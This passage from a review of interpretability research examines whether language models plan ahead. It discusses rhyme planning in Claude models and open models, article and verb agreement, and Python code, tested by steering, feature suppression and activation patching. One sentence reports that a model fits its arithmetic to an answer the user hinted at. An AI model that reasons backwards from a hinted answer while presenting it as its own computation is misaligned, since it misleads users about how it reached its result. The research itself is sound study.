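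To test this account, the researchers changed features at the line break and recorded what the model wrote. They usually suppressed a feature by setting it to minus ten times its normal activity, a value it could never reach by itself because feature activity is normally zero or positive. They also injected features that were not active, such as one for "green" that they had found in another poem. In one set of tests, the model only had to finish a second line that was already written as far as "starving". In the other, it wrote the whole second line, and the researchers estimated how often each last word occurred from 500 samples per test. The table gives the most common results that Lindsey and colleagues report.

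| Change at the line break | Ending after "His hunger was like a starving" | Last word when the model writes the whole line |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6%, bandit 3% | it 30%, gift 1%, bit 1% |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3%, red 2% |
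| Suppress the "it" sound | jaguar 35%, cobra 21%, lamb 5% | blabber 5%, grabber 4%, bar 3% |
| Suppress the "it" sound and inject an "ee" sound | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% | glee 14%, see 5%, be 3% |

The tests on sound show that the model handles rhyme and sense separately. Without the "it" sound, the model still names an animal that could be starving, but the animal no longer rhymes. With an "ee" sound, it names animals that end in "ee". Both tests are compatible with improvisation, because a model that chose its rhyme at the last moment would still need the sound and could look it up at the line break.

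The tests on particular words are harder to reconcile with improvisation, because improvising does not require a "rabbit" feature seven words early. Suppressing that feature left the "habit" features at 98% of their normal activity, and the model then almost always finished with "habit". The two candidates are therefore present together, and the researchers can remove one with little effect on the other, which meets the condition for forward planning.

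The results for "green" suggest that the model also prepares the wording. When the line already read "like a starving", the three most common endings all finished with "green", but they made up only 41% of the total. Two of them first added "gremlin" or "rat" for "starving" to describe. When the model could write the whole line, it ended with "green" in 73% of samples, although the injection was only a third as strong. It could then write a line that suited the word, such as one about the green of a garden.

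The whole-line results also show that the hidden states at the line break do little to determine the line's last word. With no intervention, only 22% of samples ended in "rabbit". Every sample began from the same hidden states, with both candidates available, and the words sampled after that made one ending or another more likely. This fits the weak improvisation claim.

Popular accounts of the study oversimplify the effect of suppressing the "rabbit" concept. Anthropic writes that the model then ends the line in "habit", which is accurate when the line has already begun with "His hunger was". But when the model wrote the whole line, suppressing "rabbit" lowered the share of lines ending in "habit" from 34% to 26%, a larger drop than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. More of the lines ended in "it" instead, as in "So with his beak, he quickly nabbed it".

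### Effects on the rest of the line

The most direct evidence that the planned word shapes earlier ones comes from a second graph, which Lindsey and colleagues traced back from "like". In this graph, the same "rabbit" features at the line break activate features for comparisons that end in a noun, which are normally active just before phrases such as "like a". Other features represent the approaching end of a rhyming line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break and let the model continue from "His hunger was", the model wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit", so its wording changed three words before "rabbit" was due.

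This is backward planning, so the strong improvisation claim is false for Claude 3.5 Haiku on this couplet. The same paper reports a second case of working backwards, in which the model fits its arithmetic to an answer the user hinted at.

The researchers also tested whether it mattered where they intervened. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at each token of the prompt in turn, and measured the probability that the line would end in "green". The probability rose only when they intervened at the line break. If the injection simply pushed the model towards the word, it should have worked elsewhere too, particularly near the end of the line. The candidate features are also active only at the line break. The model therefore does not seem to carry them from word to word, and later positions probably read them from the line break through attention.

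The sweep is less informative about suppression. In the other tests, the researchers multiplied a feature's existing activity, which would have no effect where the feature was inactive. If they did the same here, only the injection of "green" could have changed anything at positions other than the line break. The original study doesn't give steering strengths for the sweep or for a larger test on other poems. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) writes that the study documents no strengths at all. That is too harsh, since the study's diagrams give them for all the tests in the table.

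In that larger test, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In one poem, the first line was about boxes of books and a reader's delight, and the model's original second line was about a bibliophile's might. With "green", the new line was "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". With "rabbit", the stories made "pages hop and bounce like a rabbit". Neither new line rhymes with "delight", so the injected word overrode the rhyme, but the model still wrote a line that led up to it. One published success with "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word, and leaves some doubt about how strictly the researchers counted successes.

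The 70% figure measures how often the model follows a plan that someone else has inserted, not how often it makes one. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some of the words or that the model may not always plan, but the study cannot distinguish between these explanations. The transcoder's reconstruction error is above 20%, so it probably misses some features, and half is best read as a rough lower limit on how often the model represents a possible ending in advance.

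The poem is also a selected case, so it is a poor guide to how much models plan in ordinary text. The researchers report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their examples as "existence proofs" from a biased sample. Rhyme may be unusually favourable to planning, since the first line narrows the possible endings to a short list and the line break gives the model a natural place to store them.

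Nobody outside Anthropic can fully check the study, because the model and its transcoder are proprietary. Attempts with open models have given mixed results. Maar and colleagues reported planning in models as small as one billion parameters, but Jacopin did not find it at the line break in four small models.

### The same couplet in a newer model

Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small model even by the standards of October 2024, when Anthropic released it. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues revisited the couplet in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using Claude Opus 4.6 and a tool that translates hidden states into text.

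A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first receives a single hidden state and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the hidden state. Training rewards the first model for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction and improves the second model's reconstructions. In the versions the paper evaluates, the reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the hidden states. Unlike a transcoder, this tool does not limit researchers to a fixed list of features.

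At the line break after "grab it", the description repeatedly mentions a rabbit and suggests endings such as "He was a hungry rabbit". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, presents this as Opus 4.6 planning its rhyme.

The description alone is weak evidence for that. A language model wrote it, and a language model that learns of a carrot and a humorous rhyme could easily guess "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their tool could infer things the hidden state does not contain. Its early training makes this more likely, because the describing model had already practised commenting on likely continuations. Before the main training, it learned from summaries by another Claude model, which was told to list what a language model would use to predict the next part of a text. The tool also invents details. Its description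 of the couplet quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. Anthropic advises reading such descriptions for their general themes and checking them with other methods.

The researchers made such a check by editing the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and had the second model turn both the original and the edited text into hidden states. The difference between the two, Δ, gave them a direction in which to steer Opus 4.6:

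new hidden state = old hidden state + α × (length of the old hidden state) × (Δ ÷ length of Δ)

Here α sets the strength of the change, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied only at the line break. Once α was large enough, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers, and one new line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering succeeded only about half the time and produced some odd lines, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may have more influence at a different layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be inaccurate.

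The experiment supports the earlier finding that the state at the line break influences the rhyme, this time in a newer model and without a transcoder. It provides less evidence of backward planning, because the "ferocious mouse" line keeps the opening "His hunger was like a" and changes only the last two words, whereas suppressing "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku changed the construction of the sentence. Anthropic had also published the couplet in March 2025, so it may have been in Opus 4.6's training data, in which case the "rabbit" at the line break could partly be a memory of the published line. A couplet the model had never seen would better test whether it composes towards a rhyme.

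## Do other models plan their rhymes?

Researchers who work with open models can collect thousands of new first lines rather than rely on one well-known couplet, change any hidden state, and publish everything that others need to repeat the work. Four studies from 2026 tested rhyme this way, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One reports implicit planning in all 23 models it tested, while another finds no planning site at the line break in any of the four models it tested.

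A transformer can rhyme without planning. Attention gives it access to the last word of the first line at every later step, so it could write most of the second line without regard to rhyme, then look up the sound just before the last word and choose a word that fits. This would be improvisation, but it could produce good couplets. To distinguish this from planning, researchers have to find out when a model looks up the rhyme sound and whether the sound affects any word before the rhyme itself.

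The four studies changed different things in different places:

| Study | Models (parameters) | What the researchers changed | Where they changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 versions of Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 (1 to 32 billion) | Added a steering vector for a different rhyme | Last word of the first line, or the line break |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen3 models (0.6 to 14 billion) | Turned transcoder features for rhyme sounds up or down | End of the first line |
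| Ma and Rui | 14 models from Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 (0.6 to 70 billion) | Patched in a state from a line with a different rhyme | Last word of the first line, or the line break |
| Jacopin | Four small Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models (0.6 to 2.6 billion) | Turned transcoder features up or down, and patched states | Every token of the prompt, or the line break |

### Changing the sound of the first line

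Maar and colleagues had Claude models write 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as lines ending in "-ight" or "-ing". They kept 20 lines per family for testing and used the other 85 to compute steering vectors:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average hidden state for lines with the new rhyme − average hidden state for lines with the old rhyme)

They added this vector at one token and one layer, then sampled 50 versions of the second line from the model for each test line.

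Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering, and it appeared much less often only in the models that were worst at rhyming. These are best-case results, because the researchers tried all the layers and both positions and kept the combination with the largest effect. When Jacopin applied the method at a single fixed depth, Llama 3.2 3B's rhyming rate fell from 60% to 30%. In Gemma 2 2B, a slightly weaker version of the method raised the rate by 20 percentage points.

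Maar and colleagues conclude that the model represents its planned rhyme at the end of the first line, but being able to change the rhyme by steering is weak evidence of a plan. The steering usually works in the lower layers, where the hidden state at "brick" probably still represents little more than that word, so replacing its sound with that of "pain" is much like changing the word in the prompt. A model that looked up the sound only when choosing the rhyming word would also switch to the new rhyme.

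Evidence that a model plans a particular word would be stronger than evidence that it plans a sound, since the first line supplies the sound but leaves the word open. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two of the models they tested between "night" and "light", which rhyme with each other. Steering changed the probability of a given ending by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, less than when they steered between rhyme families. Both models seem to represent a target sound more strongly than a target word.

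### Reading the rhyme near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen traced how the rhyme sound passes from the first line of a couplet to the second. They had Qwen3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, which made it unlikely that the models had memorised the couplets. Five smaller Qwen3 models then wrote the second lines, always choosing the most probable token. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels counted, as in "craze" and "page".

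For each model, the researchers drew attribution graphs for up to 100 couplets that it had rhymed successfully. One came from Qwen3 14B, which followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Its graph is typical of the larger models:

1. At "stayed", features for the sound "-ayed" are active, along with features that mark the end of a line of verse.
2. The model starts the second line with little sign of planning.
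3. Partway through that line, features that usually precede the end of a line become active.
4. These features direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the end-of-line features attract it.
5. Attention brings the rhyme sound into the second line, where it raises the probability of "laid".

Hanna and Ameisen tested this account by changing the features. When they turned up the features for an approaching line end early in the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens early. Some lines rhymed repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they turned the same features down, fewer than 20% of the lines in those models rhymed, although every couplet in the sample had rhymed before. Turning down the end-of-line features in the first line had a similar effect. They also redirected the five attention heads (units within an attention layer, each with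 its own attention weights) that seemed most involved in looking back. This disrupted the rhymes less, so other heads probably carry some of the information.

The timing is close to improvisation with a memory, but it leaves some room for planning. Hanna and Ameisen defined the features for an approaching line end as those most active two to four tokens before it. If the model reads the sound then, it still has a few words in which to prepare the rhyme.

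Maar and colleagues found a different pattern in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. Two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break throughout the second line, but they significantly affect the next word only at certain points, usually towards the end.

One of their examples begins "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". After "And stood for years, enduring", the model favours "every trick". With steering towards "-ain", it favours "sun and rain". The researchers compared the scores of "sun" and "every", the words where the two endings part. Without steering, the score of "sun" was 2.6 lower. With steering, it was 5.48 higher. They then removed the steering and patched only the two heads with the outputs they had produced under steering, which put "sun" ahead by 4.61. The heads therefore account for most of the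 change:

share of the effect recovered = (4.61 + 2.6) ÷ (5.48 + 2.6) = 0.89

In the other three couplets analysed, the heads recovered 59%, 66% and 93% of the effect. The feed-forward steps in layers 30 to 39 then turn the information into predictions of particular words.

In this example, information from the end of the first line affects "sun", two words before "rain". A model that used the sound only to choose its last word would not show this effect. But the four couplets are illustrations, and the researchers chose points in the line where steering made a large difference. The couplets show that Gemma 2 9B can use the rhyme early, but not how often it does.

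### Which models use the line break?

The results for Claude 3.5 Haiku might suggest that a model can plan only if it moves information about the rhyme to the line break. Ma and Rui tested where models keep this information, using pairs of prompts whose first lines were identical except for their last words, which had similar meanings. For example, one first line was "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and the other replaced "fright" with "fear". Each prompt also included the first few words of the second line.

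They patched hidden states from the "fear" prompt into a run on the "fright" prompt and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". After a successful patch at the last word, one line continued "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they replaced one token's states at every layer. Each figure comes from 100 lines.

| Model | Switched by patching the last word | Switched by patching the line break |
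|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes can read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family, but only Gemma 3 27B makes much use of the line break. In Gemma 3, the probes' accuracy advantage at the line break over the first word of the second line grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, this advantage was clearly above zero only in the largest models.

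Patching one layer at a time showed where in Gemma 3 27B influence over the rhyme shifts from the last word to the line break. In the early layers, patching the last word readily changes the rhyme, but patching the line break does not. Around layer 30 of 62, the last word loses most of its influence and the line break gains it, a change Ma and Rui call a handoff. Patching the line break has its greatest effect at layer 33, where it switches the rhyme in 63% of lines. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs, so the 63% figure is imprecise.

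The researchers traced the handoff to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the line break, three of these heads give at least 95% of their attention to the rhyme word. Patching only those three did almost nothing, but patching all five switched the rhyme in 46% of lines. In a stricter test, the researchers let only information from the rhyme word pass through the five heads. This switched the rhyme in 57% of lines, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state at the best layer. Patching random sets of heads or the feed-forward steps had no effect.

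Maar and colleagues found much the same division when they steered the models. Steering had a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test, and in Gemma 3 27B. Size cannot be the whole explanation, since the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 responds at the line break and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 does not. Tokenization does not fully explain the division either. Gemma models treat a comma and a line break as two tokens, whereas Qwen and Llama merge them, but the smaller Gemma 3 models do not use the line break.

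Even Gemma 3 27B can rhyme without attending to the line break. Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the line break, to the last word of the first line, or to both. The model rhymed poorly only when they blocked both, although its words led up to the rhyme best when they blocked neither. This is compatible with Ma and Rui's result. When the line break and the last word point to different rhymes, the line break usually prevails in the later layers, but either can supply the rhyme if the other is missing.

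A sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 9B is active on words that rhyme with "night". It is also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, when no further rhyme is due. This suggests that the model stores the rhyme sound at a line break when the next line should rhyme, because if attention simply copied the sound of the preceding word, the feature should be active at both line breaks. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not noticeably active at line breaks, which is consistent with the failure of steering there in that model. These observations cover one rhyme family and one feature in each model, so they are only suggestive.

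### The search for a planning site in small models

In April 2026, Jacopin reported in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that two small models have a single position where intervention can change the rhyme. He uses "prolepsis" to mean that a model commits to an answer at an early layer, attention heads carry the decision forward, and no later layer corrects it.

Jacopin's prompts were four-line poems with the last word missing. In one, the third line ended in "about", so the missing word should end in "-out". He suppressed features for such words and injected a feature for "around" at each token in turn. In Gemma 2 2B, the probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 when he intervened at earlier tokens, but rose to 0.457 when he intervened at the last token of the prompt. Llama 3.2 1B showed the same pattern.

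The paper first presented this as a replication of Anthropic's planning site, but a note added in July 2026 corrected the claim. Jacopin's site was the token immediately before the rhyme, and the same intervention had no effect at the line break, where Anthropic had found its site. He now calls his site a "commitment site".

Jacopin's later study explains why the positions differ. He had selected features whose output most directly promotes a given word, and such features have the most influence just before the next word. When he injected random features, most also promoted their preferred words most strongly at the last token, though much more weakly than the selected features did. The sharp peak therefore shows where it is easiest to push the model towards a word, not where the model would normally choose its rhyme.

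The "around" feature in Gemma 2 2B also starts late, at layer 22 (numbered from 0 to 25), so injecting it at an earlier word left only the last few layers to affect the rest of the poem. Steering at the last word of the first line usually worked in much lower layers. Anthropic had found its features by tracing them back from a line the model had written. A search based on immediate output could miss features that affect only later words, through attention.

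The April paper also reported that six methods without transcoders all failed to redirect the rhyme. One of them added the average difference between rhyme groups, much as Maar and colleagues did successfully. But Jacopin added it at the last token of the prompt and counted a success only if a chosen word became the most probable, whereas Maar and colleagues changed the end of the first line and accepted any word with the right rhyme. The July note therefore limits the claim that planning is invisible without transcoders to the six methods as Jacopin tested them.

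If a prompt stops just before the rhyme, the model has no line left to plan. For the September study, Jacopin therefore ended the prompt at the last line break and let the models write the whole final line. Over 36 runs, he collected 8,640 lines, with and without interventions at that line break. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing the old rhyme and injecting "around" made "around" the first word in 703 of 720 lines. The intervention clearly changed the start of the line, but its effect did not reach the end. The model's most probable line was "Around the town, she went about", which still rhymes with the original third line.

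Jacopin then used activation patching instead of features to test Gemma 2 2B. He took pairs of poems that were identical up to the break after the third line, except for that line's last word. When he replaced the state at the break with the other poem's state at every layer, the model switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines. Without patching, the other rhyme appeared in 4 of 1,260, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The design could have detected a rate of about 1.4%. The model kept its original rhyme in 384 lines with patching and 357 without, so it rhymed less than a third of the time in either case.

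This is good evidence that Gemma 2 2B does not rely on the line break for its rhyme. Ma and Rui found the same in the small Gemma 3 models, where patching the line break switched 0% or 1% of rhymes. Patching the last word switched 37% at one billion parameters and 78% at four billion. Jacopin's patch left the original rhyme word in place, so a model that reads the sound directly from that word would have been unaffected. The result cannot show whether such a model reads the word early enough to plan with it.

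Jacopin describes the planning site as "not recovered" and treats improvisation as one possible explanation, along with insufficient scale and plans that his transcoders cannot reveal. The patching result makes such hidden plans less likely at Gemma 2 2B's line break, but he did not patch the other three models.

### Do the earlier words lead up to the rhyme?

The sharpest disagreement is between Maar and colleagues, who found backward planning in all their models, and Hanna and Ameisen, who found little of it in couplets. Both groups tested Qwen3, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the disagreement, but their tests measured different things.

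Maar and colleagues used the regeneration test, which removes the first line and the last word of the second line, then has the model finish what remains. All 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, estimated from how often the same models produced other rhyme families by accident. When a line had been written under steering, the models also tended to produce the new rhyme, about as often as they reproduced the original rhyme in ordinary lines. Steering had therefore also changed words before the rhyme. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, it turned "Soaring above where true joy will sing" into "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

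Shared meaning could produce some of this effect without any plan for a sound. The vector for "-ight" is an average over lines that end in words such as "light" and "night", so it may carry ideas of light and darkness as well as a sound. Those ideas could lead the model to write "golden", which makes "light" a likely next word. Similarly, a vector for "-ain" might carry ideas of weather and make "sun" more likely. The variety of end words in each rhyme family should weaken these associations but may not remove them. The test also does not measure how early the preparation begins, since a single well-chosen word before the rhyme could be enough to pass.

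Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme at the end of the first line by turning down the features for the old sound and turning up those for a new one. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, this produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if a matching vowel counted as a rhyme. Their search missed some rhyme features, and they often had to combine a feature for a vowel with another for a final consonant, so the results may understate how much the model's internal states at the end of the first line matter.

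They then compared two versions of the second line, one written normally and one written under steering, both with the last word removed. They kept the first line in place and steered towards the new rhyme while the model supplied the missing word. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have been more likely to produce that rhyme after it, but it was about equally likely to do so after either version.

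This result counts against strong preparation, but the test could easily miss weak preparation. With the first line in place, the model could still look up the steered sound just before the last word, so the preceding words would have a measurable effect only if they improved on that lookup. Maar and colleagues ruled out the lookup, so any information about the rhyme had to come from the second line itself. This makes their test more sensitive, but also more easily confounded by similarities of meaning. The two results are compatible if the earlier words in the second line carry some information about the rhyme but the model mostly relies on looking it up.

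Hanna and Ameisen also found that steering changed the middle of the line as well as its end, which supports this reading. In their 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the steered line diverged from the original sooner than lines that differed only through random sampling. But multiplying features by seven might disturb a line for reasons unrelated to rhyme, so the early divergence alone does not show that the model was preparing the new ending.

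They also found features for particular words that were active shortly before the rhyme in a small minority of couplets. For instance, a "night" feature was active before Qwen3 14B wrote "in the night". Such a feature could help produce the whole phrase, and the researchers regard it as a possible early form of planning. They tested such features further in prose, where larger models adapted their wording more often.

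Maar and colleagues' other measures suggest that planning and rhyming skill tend to go together. Larger models generally rhymed more consistently than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models did better than their base versions. The planning measures followed the same pattern. But among lines that reliably rhymed, models that responded to the rhyme earlier did not necessarily rhyme better. Some models even produced a suitable rhyme word before the line's natural end. A model can therefore become good at rhyming without planning further ahead.

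### When does a remembered sound become a plan?

Hanna and Ameisen count the rhyme features at the end of the first line as forward planning, so by their definition the Qwen3 models plan forward even when they do not plan backward. But those features also represent the sound of a word already in the text. If these features affect nothing until the model chooses the rhyming word, calling them a plan adds little to saying that the model retains the sound of the first line's ending.

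The same problem arises whenever a model uses something from earlier in the text. A model that repeats a character's name has a representation that causes the name to appear later, but few people would say it planned the name from its first mention. Rhyme is a borderline case because the prompt contains the sound but not the rhyming word.

Either of two findings would show that a model does more than remember a rhyme's sound, and would contradict the strong improvisation claim. The model might represent a particular word that the text has not supplied, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit" and "habit". Or it might use the sound to choose words before the rhyme, as Gemma 2 9B seems to do when it writes "sun" before reaching "rain". If the model used the sound only to choose the last word, that would not contradict the claim, however early the sound entered the hidden states.

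By this standard, the location of the rhyme matters less than the dispute over the line break suggests. A model could store the sound at the line break but use it only for the last word, or it could read the sound directly from the first line and still begin preparing several words ahead. Ma and Rui's negative results for Qwen3 and Llama 3, like Jacopin's patching result, are therefore evidence against one planning mechanism but don't rule out others.

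The evidence from open models best supports plans of a few words, with large differences between models. Gemma 2 9B is the clearest case, because its attention heads connect the rhyme to a choice of words before the end of the line. The Qwen3 models mostly look up the sound late, though the larger ones sometimes seem to prepare a closing phrase. For models below about three billion parameters, the regeneration test is the main evidence of planning, and similarities of meaning could explain part of that evidence. None of these models has shown the full pattern reported in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for candidate words at the line break also shaped the sentence leading to those words.

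A better test, which none of the four studies ran, would combine two of the existing designs. Researchers could patch the end of a line from "fright" to "fear", as Ma and Rui did, and let the model write the whole second line. They could then apply the regeneration test that Maar and colleagues used and see which rhyme the model produces. Because the two words mean nearly the same thing, a shift towards words that rhyme with "fear" would be hard to explain by a change of topic, and would show that the sound itself had influenced the words before the rhyme.

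## Do models plan outside verse?

The first line of a couplet largely fixes where the next rhyme must go and how it must sound. Ordinary sentences and programs seldom fix the position or sound of a later word, so a model that plans its rhymes may not plan ahead in other text. Researchers look for planning outside verse in places where the rules of a language make an earlier word depend on a later one, such as the English choice between "a" and "an".

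### Words that must agree with a later word

Hanna and Ameisen had the five Qwen3 models from their couplet study continue three sets of sentences. In each sentence, the next word had two possible forms, and the right one depended on a word the model had not yet written.

| Choice | Example | Sentences | Success when the less common form was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | "Someone who handles financial records is" → "an accountant" | 458 | "an": above 80% only at 14 billion parameters |
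| is / are | "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" → "is 1" | 360 | "is": 100% from 8 billion parameters |
| el / la (Spanish "the") | "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" → "el pulpo" (the octopus) | 411 | "la": never above 60% |

All the models did well on "a" and "are", but a model can get these right by always using the more common form, as the two smallest models did with "a". In the verb test, every model gave the correct number after the correct verb, but the small models also wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but did not use the result in time to choose the verb.

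In Qwen3 14B, features for "accountant" are already active at the word "is", and the attribution graph runs from them to features that promote "an". To test whether such noun features matter, the researchers set them to zero in sentences that a model had completed correctly and multiplied them by five in sentences it had got wrong. Where "an" was correct, removing the features made it less likely, and multiplying them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, so the noun seems to matter mainly when it requires "an" instead of the usual "a".

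Multiplication also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often fail to choose "an", but multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. These models had far fewer active noun features in the sentences they got wrong than in those they got right. They therefore seem to have the link from noun to article, but often represent the noun too weakly when the article is due.

A simpler mechanism could produce the same results. The output vector of the "accountant" feature might happen to point partly towards "an" and so raise its score directly. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating the interventions while holding all other features at their original values. Removing the noun features then did less damage, and multiplying them hurt as often as it helped. Most of the effect must therefore pass through later features, such as those that promote "an".

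One could also object that the model stores "an accountant" as a single unit, so writing "an" is just writing the first half. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also plan in "there is 1 dog left", where a stored unit is much less plausible. That reply covers the verbs better than the articles. But when they supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the intended noun 30% to 40% of the time, so the noun can appear without its usual article. Even if the phrase is stored as a unit, a model that writes "an" because it has "an accountant" ready is using a target beyond the next token, which the strong improvisation claim rules out.

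*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) identifies a direction in the model's hidden states that represents a word's initial sound. It reports that this part of the following word's representation affects the choice between "a" and "an". Its hypothesis is that the model anticipates the noun and chooses the article by that noun's first sound, as a human speaker does.

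The Spanish test mostly failed. Few noun features were active, and changing them had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen3's Spanish is too weak. They had more success in Chinese, where a number needs a measure word that suits the noun, much as English has "four head of cattle". In ten Chinese sentences, they replaced the noun features with those from another sentence. The models then wrote the other sentence's measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, and larger models generally did so more often. About half the effect remained when indirect effects were blocked, so the noun's meaning may promote some measure words directly.

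### Answers to questions

Maar and colleagues ran a related test on the 23 models from their rhyme study. They chose ten nouns that take "an", such as "eye", and ten that take "a", such as "heart", and combined them into 20 pairs. For each noun, they wrote 13 questions to compute steering vectors and five to test them. They also wrote seven neutral questions per pair, which either noun could answer. They steered the models much as they had for rhyme, at one token near the end of a new question.

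In all 23 models, steering made the new noun more common in the answers and shifted the choice of article, which comes before the noun, to match it. Steering usually worked best at the last word of the question, but it worked better at the question mark for Llama and Qwen models on neutral questions. When a question pointed clearly to one noun, steering toward the other noun produced it much less often than asking about it directly would. Maar and colleagues suggest that models represent the answer at several positions, so changing one is not enough.

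This evidence is broader than the evidence from the "accountant" features, but weaker. The steering vector contains the difference between the questions as well as any difference between the planned answers, so adding it is a little like asking about the heart instead of the eye. A model that chose its article directly from the question, without representing a noun, would also respond to the steering.

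A smaller test in Gemma3 27B partly addresses this problem. The researchers used 80 questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", half with the answer 1 and half with the answer 3. The model had to continue an answer that began "Now there". Steering at the question mark from 3 towards 1 changed the verb to "is" in 9.4% of answers and the number to "1" in 9.0%. For the question about keys, the figures were 93% and 58%. When the researchers put "is" into the answer without steering, the model never continued with "1". Steering must therefore have affected the number itself, not just the verb before it.

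This result comes from only ten test questions for each answer, and the one about keys could account for almost all of the average change to "is". Steering in the opposite direction, from 1 towards 3, changed the verb to "are" in 52.8% of answers but never changed the number, which suggests that steering affects the verb directly. The comparison with an inserted "is" would also be less informative in some other models. In Hanna and Ameisen's experiment, Qwen3 14B and 32B tended to write "1" after "is" even when the subtraction gave a different number.

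### Programs

In a program, the choice of a command or formula can depend on a symbol several tokens later. Nainani and colleagues searched for such cases in Gemma-2-2B, using their criteria for planning and improvisation. The model has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so checking every feature at every position in a text of 100 tokens would take tens of millions of tests. They narrowed the search in five steps:

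1. For a token that the model is about to write, find a small set of features that recovers at least 60% of the original prediction when all others are off. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature and position.
2. Keep the features that promote a token found later in the output, and group those with the same layer, position and target.
3. Subtract each group at several strengths to see whether it meets the second criterion, an influence on the text before the target.
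4. Work backwards to find the earliest position where subtracting the features still removes the target.
5. Test the remaining features for improvisation.

The researchers applied this procedure to 60 short Python exercises that the instruction-tuned model could solve. They classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised. The other 36 fitted neither label, so the study gives no reliable estimate of how often the model plans its code.

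In one exercise where the model planned, it had to find the largest number that a list of digits can form. It first sorted the list, in a line that starts with "digits" and continues with "sort". A feature for "sort" was active just before this line. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model began the line with "max_num" and never sorted the digits. In another exercise, the model sorted a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote a comma that came eight tokens before the "1". Without that feature, the model closed the bracket instead and left out the sorting rule.

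A third example is much less convincing. The model had to compute the n-th tetrahedral number, n(n+1)(n+2)/6, and the procedure traced the plan for the "2" in this formula back to the word "find" in the instructions. In the study's standard prompt, that word comes before the instructions say what to find. Information cannot pass backwards through the text, so no hidden state at "find" could depend on the formula. Suppressing the feature did make the model write a wrong function, but probably by disturbing its processing more generally. The criteria can therefore label something as planning when it is not, and the count of 13 may be too high.

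The same procedure found no planning when Gemma-2-2B completed the "grab it" couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where the model seemed to combine cues about sound with cues about compulsion, such as "had to grab".

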